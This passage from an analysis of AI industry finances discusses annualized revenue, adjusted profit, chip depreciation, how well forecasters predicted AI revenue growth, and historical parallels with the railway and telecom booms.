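The technology writer Ed Zitron has argued for years that AI companies choose measures that hide their losses. Annualized revenue is one such measure. Landymore explains that OpenAI's figure is partly a forecast, because it adds a yearly projection of customers' use to income from active subscriptions. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026), OpenAI itself supplied the September figure that proved $20 billion too high, so Zitron's suspicion was justified in that case.

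Adjusted profit can also mislead. Anthropic had adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, but a loss of $693 million without the adjustments. Cash flow is harder to dispute, and Anthropic's operations generated nearly $4 billion in cash in those six months. Paying staff in shares raised that figure, and customers who pay early can raise cash flow temporarily, but a business that lost money on every sale would struggle to generate that much cash while growing fourteenfold.

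Profit figures may overstate the financial health of the AI industry as a whole more than that of any one lab. If Nvidia sells a cloud company $10 billion of chips that cost $2.5 billion to make, it records $7.5 billion of gross profit at once. The cloud company records only $2 billion of depreciation in the first year if it assumes the chips will last five years. Together, the two companies show $5.5 billion of profit before any AI customer has paid for anything. The cloud company must still record the other $8 billion of depreciation over the next four years, even if AI customers never come.

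### The forecasting record

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that forecasters mostly underestimated AI's progress, although sceptics often assume they exaggerate its prospects. The table combines his comparisons with OpenAI's recent target, all in annualized revenue.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
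|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 (superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records) | $90 billion | About $100 billion by July |
| Largest AI company, September 2026 (the scenario *AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| All frontier AI, end of 2026 (Todd) | $225 billion | Possibly too high |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 (its own target) | About $62 billion | About $50 billion |

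Todd's $100 billion doesn't seem to depend on OpenAI's mistaken $70 billion figure. It comes from Epoch AI's July data, while the $70 billion appeared in the press in late September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Epoch AI put OpenAI's revenue at just over $40 billion in late August.

Later accounts support the total. Anthropic's third-quarter sales were $68 billion annualized. OpenAI sold $10 billion that quarter and was growing quickly, so its July sales were probably a little over $30 billion annualized. Together, the two companies' sales come to about $100 billion. Mills (2026) reports a corrected figure of $50 billion for OpenAI in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. With Todd's $65 billion for Anthropic, the September total is $115 billion, still well above what the superforecasters expected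 for December.

Forecasters haven't underestimated everything. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that median predictions were close for most of that year's tests of AI ability, with one large underestimate in cybersecurity. OpenAI's missed target in November also shows that revenue can fall short of what even insiders expect. Landymore notes that OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter exceeded Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding.

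Higher-than-forecast revenue doesn't answer Cahn's argument, because spending also exceeded expectations. The total revenue he calculates is required nearly tripled between June 2024 and October 2026. Over the same period, yearly revenue at the leading labs rose about thirtyfold from a very small base. If the labs' sales triple again while data centre spending grows slowly, the yearly shortfall could mostly disappear. If sales stay at their autumn level, the shortfall will remain even if chips last six years.

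### How useful technology can lose money

In 2024 Cahn wrote that AI would create a huge amount of economic value. He thought a glut of computing would harm "primarily" investors, while start-ups and their customers would benefit from lower prices. In Sequoia's *AI in 2026*, he expected companies to keep adopting AI without delay, but thought that the data centres of the time might become outdated. By July 2026 he was calling Anthropic's growth phenomenal and saw a clearer way for coding products to pay for the spending.

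HSBC held a similar combination of views. It called AI a "megacycle" and expected 44% of the world's adults to use OpenAI's products by 2030, but found a $207 billion shortfall in the company's finances.

Railways and telecoms are the usual precedents. Canal owners lost money because the railways succeeded, but railway investors also lost a great deal in the 19th century, on lines that later generations used. Similarly, internet companies later used much of the surplus fibre from the telecoms boom.

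After a crash, AI data centres would stay useful for less time than fibre networks did. Their buildings and power connections last for decades, but equipment makes up most of the cost and goes out of date quickly. Someone who bought unused fibre cheaply in 2002 could wait years for demand to arrive, whereas the buyer of a bankrupt data centre would have to find customers before the next generation or two of chips made the installed ones obsolete.
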